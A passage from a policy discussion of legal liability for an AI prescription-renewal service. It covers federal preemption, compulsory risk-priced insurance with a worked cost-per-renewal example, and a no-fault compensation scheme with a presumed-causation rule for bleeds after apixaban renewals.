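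American developers may eventually have more protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks many claims under state law. Doctronic has no such approval, so it cannot use this defence. If Congress passed H.R. 238 and a company obtained full approval for a prescribing AI, patients would have the benefit of a federal review before release but could lose much of their right to sue.

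Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that money is available to compensate injured patients, and an insurer that sets its price by risk gives the company a reason to drop a dangerous drug. Suppose one renewal in 50,000 causes an injury worth $250,000. The harm then averages $5 per renewal, more than the $4 Doctronic charges. If only 3% of injured patients claim, as in the Utah and Colorado study, the insurer pays out an average of 15 cents per renewal. The premium would therefore reflect a small fraction of the harm, and the insurer has little data to set it with.

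**No-fault compensation** pays injured patients whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has such a scheme for treatment injuries and in exchange bars most lawsuits for compensation. In the example above, a scheme that found and paid every injured patient would need about $5 per renewal before administrative costs, so funding it with a levy on companies would make them pay the full cost of their errors. The levy would need to vary with each company's record, because a flat levy would charge a careful company as much as a careless one.

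A no-fault scheme still has to decide whether the renewal caused the bleed. The American programme for vaccine injuries lists injuries with time limits, and presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that began within its limit. Utah could similarly presume that an apixaban renewal caused a major bleed within 30 days if the log did not show that the patient was asked about painkillers. Companies could then avoid most of these payments by asking the question and keeping the record.
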